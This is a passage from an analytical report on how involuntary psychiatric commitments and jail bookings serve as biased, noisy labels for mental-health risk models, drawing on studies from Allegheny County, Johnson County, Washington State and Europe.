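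A hospital needs a court's approval to keep someone beyond the initial hold. In the study by Emanuel and colleagues, hospitals asked to extend 51% of five-day holds, and magistrates granted 73% of those requests. The label doesn't record extensions, so it is 1 both for a person the hospital released on the second day and for a person the court kept for three months.

In Welle and colleagues' figures for 2015 to 2022, doctors' decisions vary a good deal depending on who filed the petition. The table leaves out some smaller groups.

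| Who filed the petition | Share of petitions | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 13.9% | 93.2% |
| Relative, friend or acquaintance | 43.2% | 79.6% |
| Crisis worker, clinician or other medical staff | 7.2% | 71.6% |
| Police officer | 18.6% | 65.7% |

Someone living on the street is less likely to have a relative nearby who will call the hotline, so any petition probably comes from a police officer or crisis worker. Doctors uphold a smaller share of those petitions. Officers may bring in weaker cases, or doctors may give more weight to what a colleague or a parent tells them, and the upheld rates are consistent with either explanation.

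Whether a petition is upheld also depends on the hospital. At the county's main psychiatric hospital, a psychiatrist examines the person, while at other hospitals an emergency physician can hospitalise someone involuntarily without consulting a psychiatrist. Psychiatrists uphold 70% of petitions on average and other physicians 86%. These figures don't adjust for differences between the patients, which may explain part of the 16-point gap.

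Upheld petitions are an imperfect record of who was treated in hospital. About 6% of the commitments in the New York Fed study have no inpatient stay on record, which can happen when the psychiatric unit has no free bed. People who agree to go into hospital as voluntary patients have no upheld petition, so in training data labelled by upheld petitions they are a 0, the same as people who were never in crisis. The researchers dropped 1,066 first-time cases that ended in voluntary admission.

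Doctors have also become less willing to commit patients. They upheld about 85% of petitions in 2015 and 74% in 2022, so the same patient would have been more likely to receive a positive label in older training data.

Welle and colleagues found that one in five people who go through a 302 examination die within five years, a rate about a third higher than among people diagnosed with severe mental illness. The risk is similar whether or not the doctor upheld the petition. Commitment may change a person's chance of dying, so the similar risk doesn't mean that doctors choose at random. But a developer looking for people at high risk of dying would mislabel many of them by coding everyone with a denied petition as 0.

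### The doctor on duty

In an emergency department, the next free doctor takes the most urgent patient waiting, so chance largely decides who examines whom. Emanuel and colleagues used this as a natural experiment, studying 16,630 first-time examinations of adults aged 18 to 64 by 424 physicians at 14 hospitals between June 2014 and the end of 2023. They excluded repeat patients because some hospitals try to send them back to the same doctor, and children and older people because hospitals may match them with a specialist. For each patient, they calculated how much more or less often the examining doctor had committed other patients than colleagues who worked at the same hospital, in the same month and at the same time of day.

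Doctors committed 78% of patients overall. A doctor at the 5th percentile of strictness committed 64%, and one at the 95th committed 93%. The most lenient doctor committed 11%, and 46 doctors committed every patient they examined. Patients' recorded characteristics, such as age, sex and earlier emergency visits, helped predict whether they would be committed but not whether they would get a strict or lenient doctor, as expected if patients were assigned to doctors almost at random.

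The researchers estimate from these differences that 43% of patients were judgement calls, meaning that some doctors would have committed them and others would not. If so, the doctors would all have agreed about at most 57 of every 100 patients examined. They committed 78, so at least 21 of those 78, more than a quarter, were labelled 1 partly because of who was on duty.

A model can't know which doctor a person will see, so it can't predict this part of the label. That limits the precision and recall of any model trained on the label. Assignment to doctors is close to random only within a hospital and a shift. If it were random overall, the errors would be about equally common in every group and would add noise to the label without biasing it. But people tend to go to a hospital near home, and hospitals differ in their habits and in whether a psychiatrist does the examination. A neighbourhood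 whose residents usually see emergency physicians could therefore have more positive labels than an equally ill neighbourhood next to the psychiatric hospital.

The errors are also spread unevenly across illnesses. Among patients whose diagnoses the county could see, 35% of those whose cases were judgement calls had a serious mental illness on record, compared with 41% of everyone examined.

### When one label causes another

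The study's main question was whether commitment prevents harm. A simple comparison of committed and released patients shows no significant difference in later deaths or violent-crime charges. But doctors try to commit the people at greatest risk, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of commitment.

Comparing strict and lenient doctors avoids most of this problem. A patient whose doctor's commitment rate is 10 points higher is 8.3 points more likely to be committed. The study's results table shows that the same patient is 0.21 points more likely to face a violent-crime charge within three months. (The paper's text gives a much larger figure for the charge, which doesn't fit the table.) Dividing the increase in charges by the increase in commitments gives the effect of commitment itself on the judgement-call patients' risk of a charge, which the researchers put at 2.6 percentage points.

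Without commitment, 3.3% of these patients would have faced a violent-crime charge within three months, and 1.1% would have died by suicide or overdose. Commitment raised these figures to about 5.9% and 2.1%. The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors implying a plausible range of roughly 0.4 to 4.8 percentage points for the increase in charges and 0.2 to 1.8 points for the increase in deaths. After a year the estimated increases were 3.3 and 2.4 points, and the extra deaths come to an estimated 17 a year.

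The division is valid only if the examining doctor affects later outcomes solely through the decision to commit. Nobody can test that directly, but it is plausible here because a different team treats patients on the ward, and because strict doctors' patients were no more likely than others to have their stays extended. The researchers reran the analysis in 19 other ways, and the effect on charges was similar throughout. The effect on deaths was always positive but lost statistical significance in three versions, including one that counted deaths whether or not the person had first spent time in jail. The evidence about deaths is therefore good but weaker than the evidence about charges.

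Lost work and housing may explain part of the harm. Earnings fell by about $1,100 in the quarter after the examination, and people who hadn't used a shelter in the previous year became 1.5 percentage points more likely to use one in the following month, though this result is only weakly significant. Committed patients were no more likely than released ones to get outpatient care, case management or their antipsychotic prescriptions. The researchers found no good evidence that lower drug tolerance after a hospital stay was responsible. They also used the random assignment of delegates to test whether being taken in for examination does harm by itself, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

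None of this applies to people whom every doctor would commit. It also may not hold in a county where doctors commit fewer people, because the borderline patients there would be more ill. Allegheny County's doctors may be unusually cautious because in 2012 a man with a history of involuntary hospitalisation shot nine people at a Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital, killing two.

For a model that uses several labels, the finding means that one labelled event can help to cause another. Suppose two equally ill people have a crisis in the same week. One sees a strict doctor, spends five days in hospital, loses a job and is charged with assault a month later. The other sees a lenient doctor and goes home. The first may end up with two of the street model's events and the second with none. The county treats a high risk of several events as a sign of severe illness, but in this example the difference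 comes from the doctors' decisions.

How much this affects the street model is uncertain. The study counted violent-crime charges, while the model's label is any jail booking. When the researchers counted all charges, the increase was 1.5 points and could easily be due to chance. The study also combined overdose with suicide, which the model doesn't use. Only 3% of the people in the study had used a shelter in the previous year, and 56% had held a job, so most of them had little in common with the outreach team's clients. Even if the effect carried over in full, it would explain almost none of the jail bookings on the county's list, because only 23 of the top 100 people had an upheld petition, and 2.6% of 23 is less than one extra charge.

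Jail can also be an alternative to hospital. Among people brought in by police, researchers found no effect of commitment on violent-crime charges. They suspect that police arrest some of the people whom doctors release, which would raise charges among the released and hide any effect on the committed. In such cases, the doctor's decision determines whether the episode appears in hospital or jail records.

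### The county's response

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which employs one of the study's authors, did not dispute the findings. In its *Statement from Allegheny County DHS* (2025), it wrote that the present system "does not always produce the outcomes we intend". It said that it was working with hospitals to re-examine how they train physicians to evaluate petitions, and exploring data-based tools to support the decision. It also listed new services, including teams of behavioural health workers who answer some 911 calls in place of police, and a street-based treatment programme for people with serious mental illness who sleep outdoors. The description of that programme fits the Street Stabilization Team.

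Pim Welle told Pittsburgh's Public Source, for its article *When care is compulsory*, that it would be a "tragic conclusion" to abolish the 302 system, but that the county should commit fewer people in the grey area. His colleague Alex Jutca said that doctors' decisions shouldn't vary enough to make such a study possible. Awais Aftab, a psychiatrist whom the researchers had consulted about the commitment process, was incredulous at first but found no flaw that would account for the result. He blamed fear of liability, since a doctor who releases someone may be held responsible for what happens next, while the harm from an unnecessary commitment comes later and is harder to trace.

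The department also said it was considering court-ordered outpatient treatment. Morgan Shields, who studies the quality of inpatient psychiatric care, called this an inappropriate conclusion to draw from evidence that forced treatment can do harm. Nev Jones, of the University of Pittsburgh, wanted the county to ask people who had been committed what went wrong, which administrative records can't show.

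If the new training works, doctors would uphold fewer petitions for the same symptoms, and a model trained on outcomes from 2024 and 2025 would predict too many commitments. The cases that no longer led to commitment would mostly be judgement calls, so the label might become a better sign of severe illness. But a developer who combined years from before and after the change would be mixing two different labels.

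### Ethnic differences in who is committed

Black residents make up 13.5% of Allegheny County's population and are the subjects of 32.1% of its 302 petitions. For White residents the figures are 77.5% and 65.2%, so the petition rate per head is about 2.8 times as high for Black residents. Doctors uphold 75.2% of petitions for Black people and 79.8% of those for White people. This lowers the ratio only to about 2.7 for upheld petitions, so nearly all of the difference arises before the examination.

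Welle and colleagues found no substantial differences by race in the likelihood of a petition being upheld, but similar rates don't prove equal treatment. If people file petitions about Black residents on weaker grounds, doctors who applied one standard to everyone would uphold a noticeably smaller share of them. Doctors who see Black patients as more dangerous, as Aftab suggests clinicians tend to, could uphold enough of the weaker petitions to make the rates look alike. Without a separate measure of how ill each person was, the rates are consistent with either equal treatment or this bias.

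American evidence on children shows a similar pattern. Edgcomb, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Health Record–Integrated Legal Documentation to Measure Involuntary Mental Health Detention*, examined 3,440 mental-health emergency visits by children aged 10 to 17 in Los Angeles. Of these children, 22% were detained. The odds of detention were 1.33 times as high for Black children as for the rest, unadjusted for diagnosis or severity. About half of the detained children had arrived under a hold that a mental-health clinician then ended. Among detained children, Black children were about as likely as others to have a clinician start or continue the hold. The difference between hospitals was much larger, with odds of detention 11 times as high at the academic medical centre, where psychiatry staff work around the clock, as at the community hospital. The two hospitals probably receive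 different patients, though.

*Ethnic inequalities in involuntary admission under the Mental Health Act* (Fonseca Freitas, Walker and colleagues, 2023) adjusts for more factors. It covers 18,569 adults admitted to psychiatric hospital for the first time in South London between 2008 and 2021, and 35% of these admissions were involuntary. The table shows some of the ethnic groups, and its last column gives the odds of involuntary rather than voluntary admission relative to White British patients, after adjusting for age, sex, migration, homelessness, neighbourhood deprivation, diagnosis and the care each patient had received in the previous year.

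| Group | Admissions that were involuntary | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| White British | 23% | 1 |
| Black African | 52% | 2.32 |
| Black Caribbean | 50% | 2.24 |
| Black British or other Black | 49% | about 2.3 |
| Chinese | 52% | 2.82 |

The unadjusted percentages imply an odds ratio of about 3.6 for Black African patients, which falls to 2.32 after adjustment. At that ratio, if a White British patient had a 23% chance of an involuntary admission, a comparable Black African patient would have a chance of about 41%. Ten of the 14 minority groups had significantly higher odds than White British patients.

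Adding earlier care to the model barely changed the ratios, although the researchers had expected it to explain part of the gap. Patients who had received psychological therapy had 34% lower odds of involuntary admission, and those with a care plan had 23% lower odds. Black African patients were less likely to have had either, but these differences were too small to explain much of the gap. Black Caribbean patients had more outpatient appointments before admission than White British patients, which counts against the common claim that minority patients are committed because they don't engage with services.

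### Sicker on arrival, or treated differently?

One explanation for the remaining difference is that Black patients reach hospital later and more severely ill, perhaps because earlier help was poor or because they had reason to avoid it. The other is that clinicians, police and petitioners respond more forcefully to a Black person than to a White person with the same symptoms.

The South London study can't separate the effects of severity and prejudice, because its only measure of severity is diagnosis, and two people with schizophrenia may arrive in very different states. Patients with more appointments had somewhat higher odds of involuntary admission, and the researchers think clinicians' unrecorded perception of risk probably led to both the appointments and the admissions. That perception could reflect severity or prejudice. Adjusting for diagnosis may also hide some of the unequal treatment,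 because a diagnosis is itself a clinician's judgement, and clinicians may diagnose psychosis more readily in Black patients.

The two explanations have opposite consequences for a label. Suppose hospitals commit 40 people from one group of 10,000 and 20 from another group of the same size. If 80 people in the first group and 40 in the second had a severe crisis, and doctors committed half of them in each group, then the label records the same share of crises in both. A model is then right to give the first group higher scores, and lowering those scores to make the groups equal would take help away from people who need it.

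Alternatively, 80 people in each group may have had a severe crisis, with doctors committing half of them in the first group and a quarter in the second. The label then makes the first group look twice as needy as the second, although their need is equal, and equally ill people in the second group lose places. The labels are identical in the two cases, so a model trained on them would be too.

If unequal treatment explains why Black people are hospitalised involuntarily more often, the label overstates their illness, whereas the cost label that Obermeyer and colleagues studied understated it. A higher score may benefit a Black person by bringing more offers of housing or voluntary care, but it can do harm if staff take it as evidence of dangerousness or if the extra attention leads to another petition.

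A third possibility is that patients differ in how willing they are to consent to admission. Every patient in the South London study was ill enough to be admitted, and the label is 0 if the patient agreed to go in and 1 if not. Someone who distrusts the hospital, perhaps after being treated badly there, is more likely to refuse, and so more likely to be labelled 1 than an equally ill patient who trusts it. The rate of 1s could therefore differ between groups even if doctors treated everyone the same. A developer who used involuntary admission as the training label in these data would code 65% of the patients as 0, although all of them had needed a psychiatric bed.

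To separate the explanations, researchers would need someone who did not know the patient's ethnicity or legal status to rate severity on arrival. Routine ratings by hospital staff would be less reliable, since staff who see a patient arrive with the police may rate the same behaviour as more aggressive.

### Clinical models that predict involuntary admission

European hospitals have trained models on the same kind of label, mostly to find out what leads to coercion and how to prevent it. In two of these studies, the models classify past admissions as voluntary or involuntary, which is easier than predicting who in a whole county will be committed next year.

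Silva, Gholam and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting involuntary hospitalization in psychiatry*, used 25,584 admissions to the four psychiatric hospitals of the Swiss canton of Vaud between 2013 and 2017, of which 38% were involuntary. They used 23 features to train a decision tree, a random forest (which combines the predictions of many trees) and logistic regression, a standard statistical model. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of involuntary and voluntary admissions that a model classifies correctly, was between 68% and 72%, where guessing would give 50%. The models correctly classified 81% to 86% of the voluntary admissions but only 54% to 58% of the involuntary ones. Logistic regression did as well as the newer methods.

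The decision tree used only three variables: a staff rating of aggressive behaviour, who had referred the patient, and the main diagnosis. Among patients with at least moderately severe aggression, 68% of those referred by someone else were admitted involuntarily, compared with 21% of those who had referred themselves. So one of the model's best predictors describes how the patient came to the hospital, and patients who seek help themselves have largely consented already.

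*Identification of risk factors for involuntary psychiatric hospitalization* (Karasch, Schmitz-Buhl and colleagues, 2020) used 5,764 cases from Cologne in 2011. Its best decision trees had an AUC of about 0.77. The strongest predictors were a diagnosis of dementia or another organic disorder, psychosis, suicidal behaviour on admission, arrival outside normal working hours and no outpatient treatment beforehand. Arrival time reflects which services were open more than how ill someone was. Adding data on the patient's neighbourhood, such as unemployment and purchasing power, did not improve the predictions.

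The researchers included all 1,773 detained cases but only a sample of the voluntary ones, so detentions made up 31% of their data, compared with about 17% of actual admissions. The model's probabilities would therefore be too high if a hospital used them unadjusted. The label also combines patients detained from the start with patients who came in voluntarily and were detained later. Peters, Schmitz-Buhl and colleagues (2022) report in *Determinants of compulsory hospitalisation* that the second group made up 20.6% of these detained patients. The South London study counted only detentions within two days of admission, so it would have labelled many of that group as not detained.

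The Danish model comes closest to what Allegheny County does, because it predicts future admissions. Perfalk, Damgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting involuntary admission following inpatient psychiatric treatment using machine learning*, trained it on electronic health records from the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region. According to Aarhus University's *Artificial intelligence can predict involuntary admission and pave the way for prevention*, it identifies patients at high risk of involuntary admission in the six months after they leave hospital from a voluntary stay. It therefore scores only people who have recently been in psychiatric care, and can't find those who have had no contact with services. In Allegheny County, 28% of people on Medicaid had used no behavioural health service in the year before their first 302.

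None of these models could be used unchanged in another country. Swiss law allows involuntary admission when a person needs treatment that can't be provided in another way, and it doesn't require danger, as Pennsylvania and Cologne do. Silva and colleagues cite annual rates from 14.5 involuntary hospitalisations per 100,000 people in Italy to 282 in Austria. Severe mental illness can't be 19 times as common in Austria as in Italy, so most of the difference must come from laws, bed availability and local practice.

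Researchers paid little attention to ethnicity when testing the models' accuracy. The Lausanne researchers found no significant difference in nationality between voluntary and involuntary patients, but they report accuracy for all patients together. Nationality is also a poor guide to ethnicity. In Cologne, an earlier analysis of the same cases had found that patients with psychosis and a migrant background were among those at highest risk of detention. The later study compared its five models by AUC across the whole validation sample, which can't show whether the models made more errors for migrants.

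Most of the nine studies in the scoping review *The development of early warning scores or alerting systems* also judged performance by AUC. They built models of adverse events in psychiatric settings, which ranged from other forms of coercion, such as mechanical restraint, to violent offences. Outside psychiatry, *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reviewed 45 prominent papers on models for heart disease and COVID-19 and found none that evaluated a fairness metric.

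## Jail booking as a label

An involuntary hospitalisation requires a doctor to examine the person, but a jail booking can happen without anyone assessing their mental state. Police officers and judges decide who goes to jail, and their reasons may have little to do with illness.

### From the street to the jail register

Suppose a man with untreated psychosis is shouting at customers outside a shop. Nothing enters the records unless somebody calls the police or a patrol comes by, and both are more likely if he is homeless and has no private place to stay. The officer who arrives can calm him down and leave, bring in a mental-health worker, take him to an emergency department, give him a written notice to appear in court, or arrest him and take him to jail. His symptoms are the same in every case, but his jail-booking label is 1 only if the officer takes him to jail.

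Local policy affects whether police book someone into jail. *Reducing Incarceration through Prioritized Interventions* (Salomon, Bauman and colleagues, 2017) reports that several police departments in Johnson County, Kansas, have social workers who respond alongside officers, partly to prevent trips to jail. A town without such workers would probably have more bookings for the same amount of illness. The county's jail data also leave out police contacts that don't end in a booking, so a model trained on the data can't learn from those contacts.

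A notice to appear can still lead to jail. If the man misses his court date, a judge may issue a bench warrant for his arrest, and the next officer who checks his name can take him to jail. He may have missed the date because he was too unwell to keep track of it, the reminder went to an old address, or he couldn't afford to get there. A booking on that warrant has little to do with what he did outside the shop.

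A person's conduct matters most to whether they are booked when an officer arrests them for an assault, or a judge signs an arrest warrant after an investigation. For offences that officers find by looking for them, such as drug possession, bookings depend heavily on where officers look. Illness and poverty probably matter most in bookings for missed court dates. Salomon and colleagues note that many bookings in the United States follow low-level, non-violent misdemeanours, and officers generally have more discretion over these than over violent crimes.

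### Arrest as a measure of offending

An agency that treats bookings as a sign of what people do needs to know how closely arrests follow offences. Criminologists have tended to trust arrests as a measure of offending most for violent crime, partly because the racial make-up of the people arrested roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe in surveys. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this measure with police reports from 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. They analysed about 3.5 million violent incidents with one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or White, and calculated how often each type of offence led to an arrest.

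| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

For every offence, White offenders were more likely than Black offenders to be arrested, though the gaps for murder and rape were small. On these figures, arrests for assault and robbery understate offending by Black people relative to White people.

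Much of Tennessee's 20-percentage-point gap in arrest rates between Black and White offenders comes from where the offences happened. Memphis police made an arrest in 26% of recorded simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Black and White offenders had similar arrest rates within each area, but half of the state's incidents with a Black offender took place in Memphis, where arrests were less common.

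If two people each have a 40% chance of committing a simple assault that the police hear about, then at those arrest rates the chance of being arrested for it is about 10% for the one in Memphis and 22% for the one in Nashville. A model trained on arrests from both cities would learn to score the person in Nashville about twice as high, provided its features revealed where people lived.

After the researchers also adjusted for the circumstances of each incident, such as weapons, injuries and whether the victim knew the offender, race had a very small association with arrest for assaults. For robbery, the odds of arrest were about 27% higher for White offenders. But the association changed in size, and sometimes in direction, depending on which incidents the researchers weighted most heavily. White offenders were usually more likely than Black offenders to be arrested when the victim was White,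 but this difference was weaker or reversed when the victim was Black. The researchers concluded that no single estimate of the effect of race was reliable.

They suggest that arrest rates may be lower in places with more Black offenders because police put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or because residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them. The data can't separate the two explanations. Some of the variation may come from incomplete reporting, because a police agency that fails to report incidents without an arrest will seem to solve nearly every crime. The analysis also covers only crimes known to the police, and victims reported only about two in five violent victimisations in 2019.

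The bias goes in the opposite direction for drug and traffic offences. These offences rarely have a victim who calls the police, so officers mostly find them through stops and searches. Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that members of racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for these offences. A jail-booking label treats an assault charge and a drug possession charge the same, so its net error for Black residents could go in either direction, depending on the local mix of charges. A county could learn more by examining each type of charge separately.

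### What the Johnson County model predicts

Since 2016, Johnson County, in the suburbs of Kansas City, has been developing a model to predict jail bookings, first with the University of Chicago and then with Carnegie Mellon University. The first version covered people who had been in contact with both the jail and the county's mental health centre. Of the 200 people it ranked as highest risk, 51% went to jail in the following year.

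*Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (Rodolfa, Yoder and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version of the model and a field trial of it. The developers trained and tested the model on people who had left the county's jail in the past three years and were not currently in it, a group of about 27,000 at any time. For outreach, they narrowed this group to the roughly 8,000 who lived in the county and had some record of a mental-health problem. That record could be contact with the mental health centre, a result from a jail screening questionnaire, or an ambulance crew's note mentioning psychiatric, behavioural or substance-use issues.

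The label is 1 if the person has a new jail booking within a year through an arrest by an officer on patrol, an arrest warrant or a bench warrant. The developers left out bookings that followed a conviction, since these usually stem from an earlier arrest and outreach could no longer prevent them. County staff wanted bench warrants in the trial's count of bookings because a missed court date may be easy to prevent. That is a good reason if the aim is to keep people out of jail, but bench warrants make the label worse at finding severe illness because they add people who missed court only because they had no way of getting there.

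Of the 100 people the model scored highest in the final test year, 82 went to jail, 4.8 times the rate in the whole cohort. This implies a base rate of about 17%, or some 4,600 of 27,000 people, so these 82 were less than 2% of everyone booked. The model's precision was 12% higher than that of ranking people by their number of bookings in the previous year, so about 73 of the top 100 in that ranking went to jail.

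More than 80% of the people ranked at the top had left jail within the past 60 days, compared with fewer than 10% of everyone else. A majority were under 30, and about three-quarters were under 25 at their first booking. None of these facts is about mental illness. Someone who left jail last month may have an open case and could be booked again for missing a court date or breaking a condition of release, whatever their state of mind. Mental illness affects the selection mainly through the filter that reduces 27,000 people to 8,000, which requires only that a problem be on record. Someone with one old ambulance note about drinking passes it, as does someone with untreated schizophrenia.

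The 82 also comes from the larger group, which includes people with no recorded mental-health problem, whom the outreach team would never have contacted. Among people who were later booked, the model selected a larger share of White people than of others, but this comparison also relies on booking records.

### The field trial

The county's Mobile Crisis Response Team could approach 100 people a month. The researchers designed a trial to test whether it should choose those at highest risk, because they suspected that these people's problems might be too severe for a phone call and a visit to help.

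The researchers randomly assigned each eligible person, once, to an outreach group or a control group, and sorted people into tiers by score. The high tier was the top fifth of scores, the medium tier the middle fifth and the low tier the bottom two-fifths. People between the 60th and 80th percentiles belonged to no tier. Each month the outreach team received 40 names drawn from the 50 highest-scoring people in the outreach group, 40 drawn at random from the medium tier and 20 from the low tier. The team did not know which tier each person came from. The researchers drew matching lists from the control group, whose members could still get the centre's usual services.

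People entered the trial between May 2019 and January 2020. Team members telephoned first and then visited people at home, until the pandemic made them send a letter instead. The researchers followed everyone for a year and compared the groups as assigned, including people the team never reached. This comparison measures the effect a county would get from running the programme, which is smaller than the effect on the people who spoke to someone.

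The paper gives the number of participants as 3,221, with 1,009 in the high tier, 1,475 in the medium and 737 in the low. But its table of group sizes adds up to only 1,523 different people, 508 of them in the high tier. The smaller count fits the results better. The reported standard error for the effect on bookings is 4.5 percentage points, and it should be about 4.4 with 508 people and about 3.1 with 1,009.

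The table shows the results for the high tier. The ranges are 95% intervals worked out from the reported standard errors.

| Outcome within a year | Control group | Estimated effect of outreach | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any service from the mental health centre | 16% | +10.8 points | +3.9 to +17.7 |
| Admission to one of the centre's programmes | 10% | +4.5 points | −1.0 to +10.0 |
| Any ambulance call-out | 17% | −2.9 points | −9.2 to +3.4 |
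| Any arrest (two largest cities only) | 24% | −6.0 points | −13.3 to +1.3 |
| Any jail booking | 51% | −3.7 points | −12.5 to +5.1 |
| Days in jail | 44.1 | −11.8 days | −25.1 to +1.5 |

Outreach clearly brought more people into contact with the mental health centre. The other estimates are all in the hoped-for direction, but each is compatible with no effect. The evidence is weakest for jail bookings, the event the model predicts. If the true effect is 3.7 percentage points, the team prevents one person's return to jail for every 27 people it approaches, and a trial would need nearly 2,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

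Service use also rose in the medium and low tiers, but by less than in the high tier. Ambulance call-outs fell in all three tiers, by about 3 points in both the medium and high tiers, and the researchers estimated a fall of 2.7 points for those two combined (p = 0.12). The effects on arrests, bookings and days in jail in the lower tiers were small and inconsistent in direction. The researchers give detailed estimates only for the high tier, and conclude that outreach worked best there. That conclusion is reasonable for service use. For criminal-justice outcomes, however, they don't report a test of whether the effects differed between tiers, and there was less to prevent in the lower tiers because fewer people there went to jail.

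The arrest and booking figures measure different things. The arrest data come only from Olathe and Overland Park, which have 54% of the county's population, and include people whom officers released with a notice to appear. The booking data cover the whole county and include many bench warrants. Outreach might have prevented minor arrests without affecting warrants already issued, or the difference might be due to chance. Days in jail are even harder to interpret. The researchers treat them as a sign of how serious a person's situation was, but people who can't pay bail also stay longer.

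The pandemic disrupted both the outreach and the use of jail bookings as a label. The jail had been booking about 1,100 people a month, and bookings then fell by about 40% on average, though mental illness surely didn't fall by that much. A model trained on those months would underestimate bookings once policing returned to normal. Every participant's follow-up year overlapped with the pandemic, but at least half of that year came before the pandemic for those who joined before October 2019. The estimated effect of outreach on bookings was a fall of 5.4 points for these earlier participants and 1.7 points for the rest, and neither estimate is distinguishable from zero.

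### Risk, need and benefit

The trial separates risk, benefit and need, which a ranked list tends to conflate. Risk is E[Y(0) | X], as before, which here is the chance of a booking without outreach. Benefit is E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X], where Y(1) is the outcome with outreach, so it is the amount by which outreach lowers that chance. Neither formula includes need, in the sense of illness or distress.

If outreach would not change one person's 80% chance of jail but would lower another's from 40% to 25%, its benefit is zero for the first and 15 percentage points for the second. A model of risk ranks the first person higher, although the outreach team would prevent more bookings by visiting the second. If the outcome is defined as jail, models of risk and of benefit would both miss a severely psychotic person who lives quietly with relatives.

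Rodolfa and colleagues could not measure need directly because they had no assessments of people's mental health, so they used contact with the county's mental health centre as a sign that needs were being met. In the control group, people with higher jail scores had more contact with the centre, and the researchers point out that mental illness is common among people in jail. But they acknowledge that the centre runs programmes specifically for people in jail or recently released. A person who is booked often would therefore meet its staff more often than an equally ill person who stayed out of jail. The data also omit other providers, to which the centre sometimes refers people.

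Of the 100 people with the highest scores in January 2019, only 10 had any contact with the centre in the following month. Outreach could therefore reach people whom existing services were missing, though the other 90 did not necessarily need psychiatric care.

### Washington's competency referrals

*Predicting Referrals for Competency Evaluation* (2018), a report by Washington State's Department of Social and Health Services, describes a model that predicts whether adults on Medicaid will be referred for a competency evaluation within six months. This outcome involves both the criminal courts and a suspicion of mental illness. Under state law, a court must arrange an expert evaluation when there is genuine doubt about whether a defendant can understand the proceedings or assist in their own defence, according to a bill analysis from the Washington State Legislature.

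This label indicates severe illness more directly than a booking does, because somebody in the courtroom must have noticed a problem. It still misses anyone the police never arrested. It can also include people who were only intoxicated. The department mentions anecdotal evidence that courts in some places refer many defendants at their first hearing, before drugs have worn off.

Referrals also depend on how the system works. They surged after a federal court ruled in April 2015 that the state was taking too long over evaluations. Between 2013 and mid-2018, monthly referrals rose from 258 to 403, while the number of people arrested each month fell from 11,871 to 10,724. The department attributes the surge to changes in how the courts and related services behaved.

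The model's AUC was 0.79. Only about 0.12% of monthly records were followed by a referral, so even among the tenth of records with the highest scores, the rate was below 1%. Among the top 0.1%, 20.6% were followed by a referral, 41.4% by an arrest, 31.4% by a psychiatric admission and 36.6% by homelessness, so the model picked out people with many other troubles despite its narrow label. The model included race as a feature. The department argued that this might help reduce racial disproportion, since the scores would lead to offers of care, but said it would consult communities before using the scores.

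Washington State DSHS's *Predicting Referrals for Competency Evaluation* (2023) explains that the state never put its predictive model into use and instead lists everyone with at least two referrals in the past 24 months. Of people with exactly two referrals, 18.5% had another within six months, compared with 42.9% of those with five or more. Among people in the model's top 0.1% who had fewer than two referrals, less than 15% were referred within six months. The rule was also fairer to people who had never enrolled in medical, food or cash assistance, who were at a disadvantage in the model because their records contained little data. In January 2021, the state stopped limiting the list to people with recent assistance, and the list grew.

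The rule misses the same kind of people as the label, because only those with at least two earlier referrals can be on the list. Someone in a first psychotic episode has to go through the courts twice before FPATH, the state's outreach programme, will look for them.

The evaluations of FPATH show that a programme can reach people at very high risk and get many of them into treatment without any detectable change in the event that put them on its list. Washington State DSHS (2026) compared 149 people who enrolled in 2022 and 2023 with similar people who did not. In the following year, 84% of those enrolled received outpatient mental-health treatment, against 32% of the comparison group. Enrolled people also used more crisis services, and 34% had a stay in a community psychiatric facility, against 22%. There was no measurable difference in competency referrals or criminal-justice outcomes,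 as in an earlier evaluation of 180 people. Both studies matched people on their records rather than assigning them at random, and with so few participants they could have missed a modest effect.

The extra psychiatric stays could mean that outreach workers got ill people into hospital who would not otherwise have been admitted, or that enrolled people became more unwell. A model that used psychiatric admission as its label would count all of these stays as harm. Washington's housing programme for a similar group raises the same difficulty. Its participants had fewer new misdemeanour charges than the comparison group (39% against 49%) but more court orders for treatment to restore competence (20% against 12%). More than 40% of participants with such an order received treatment in the community, which was not an option in the comparison regions.

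### Re-arrest and violent crime

Re-arrest requires less court involvement than a competency referral. Falconer, El-Hay and colleagues (2017), in *Integrated multisystem analysis in a mental health and criminal justice ecosystem*, linked arrest records to publicly funded mental-health services in part of the southern United States. Everyone in the study had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, bipolar disorder or major depression, which removes one of the doubts about Johnson County's cohort. Their model predicted re-arrest among people who had stayed out of jail for the first three months after release. A model using only age, sex and race had an AUC of 0.60, and adding diagnosis, past arrests and services received raised it to only 0.67.

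The study offers some evidence that arrests are linked to illness. Among 10,307 people who had not been admitted to a crisis unit in their first three months in the system, those with a past arrest were later admitted at about 2.5 times the rate of the others, after adjustment for age, sex, race and diagnosis. Before adjustment, people with schizophrenia were re-arrested at 1.5 times the rate of people with major depression. Part of the link may arise because police can bring a person they know to a crisis unit as well as to jail. The comparison of strict and lenient doctors in Allegheny County also suggested that commitment can lead to charges.

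The unadjusted re-arrest rate for Black people in the study was 1.31 times that of others. The researchers list race among the risk factors, but their data can't show how much of the difference comes from behaviour and how much from policing.

The Oxford Mental Illness and Violence tool (OxMIV) uses a stricter label: a violent offence within a year that led to a conviction. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues built the tool from national registers covering 75,158 Swedish patients with schizophrenia-spectrum or bipolar disorders, and reported it in *Identification of low risk of violent crime in severe mental illness* (2017). Convictions record offending more consistently in Sweden than in many other countries, because Swedish courts convict regardless of mental disorder and the law allows no plea bargaining at conviction. In many countries a conviction would be a poor label, because courts acquit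 or divert some defendants on grounds of mental illness and others plead guilty to lesser charges. Even in Sweden, convictions leave out offences that nobody reported or solved.

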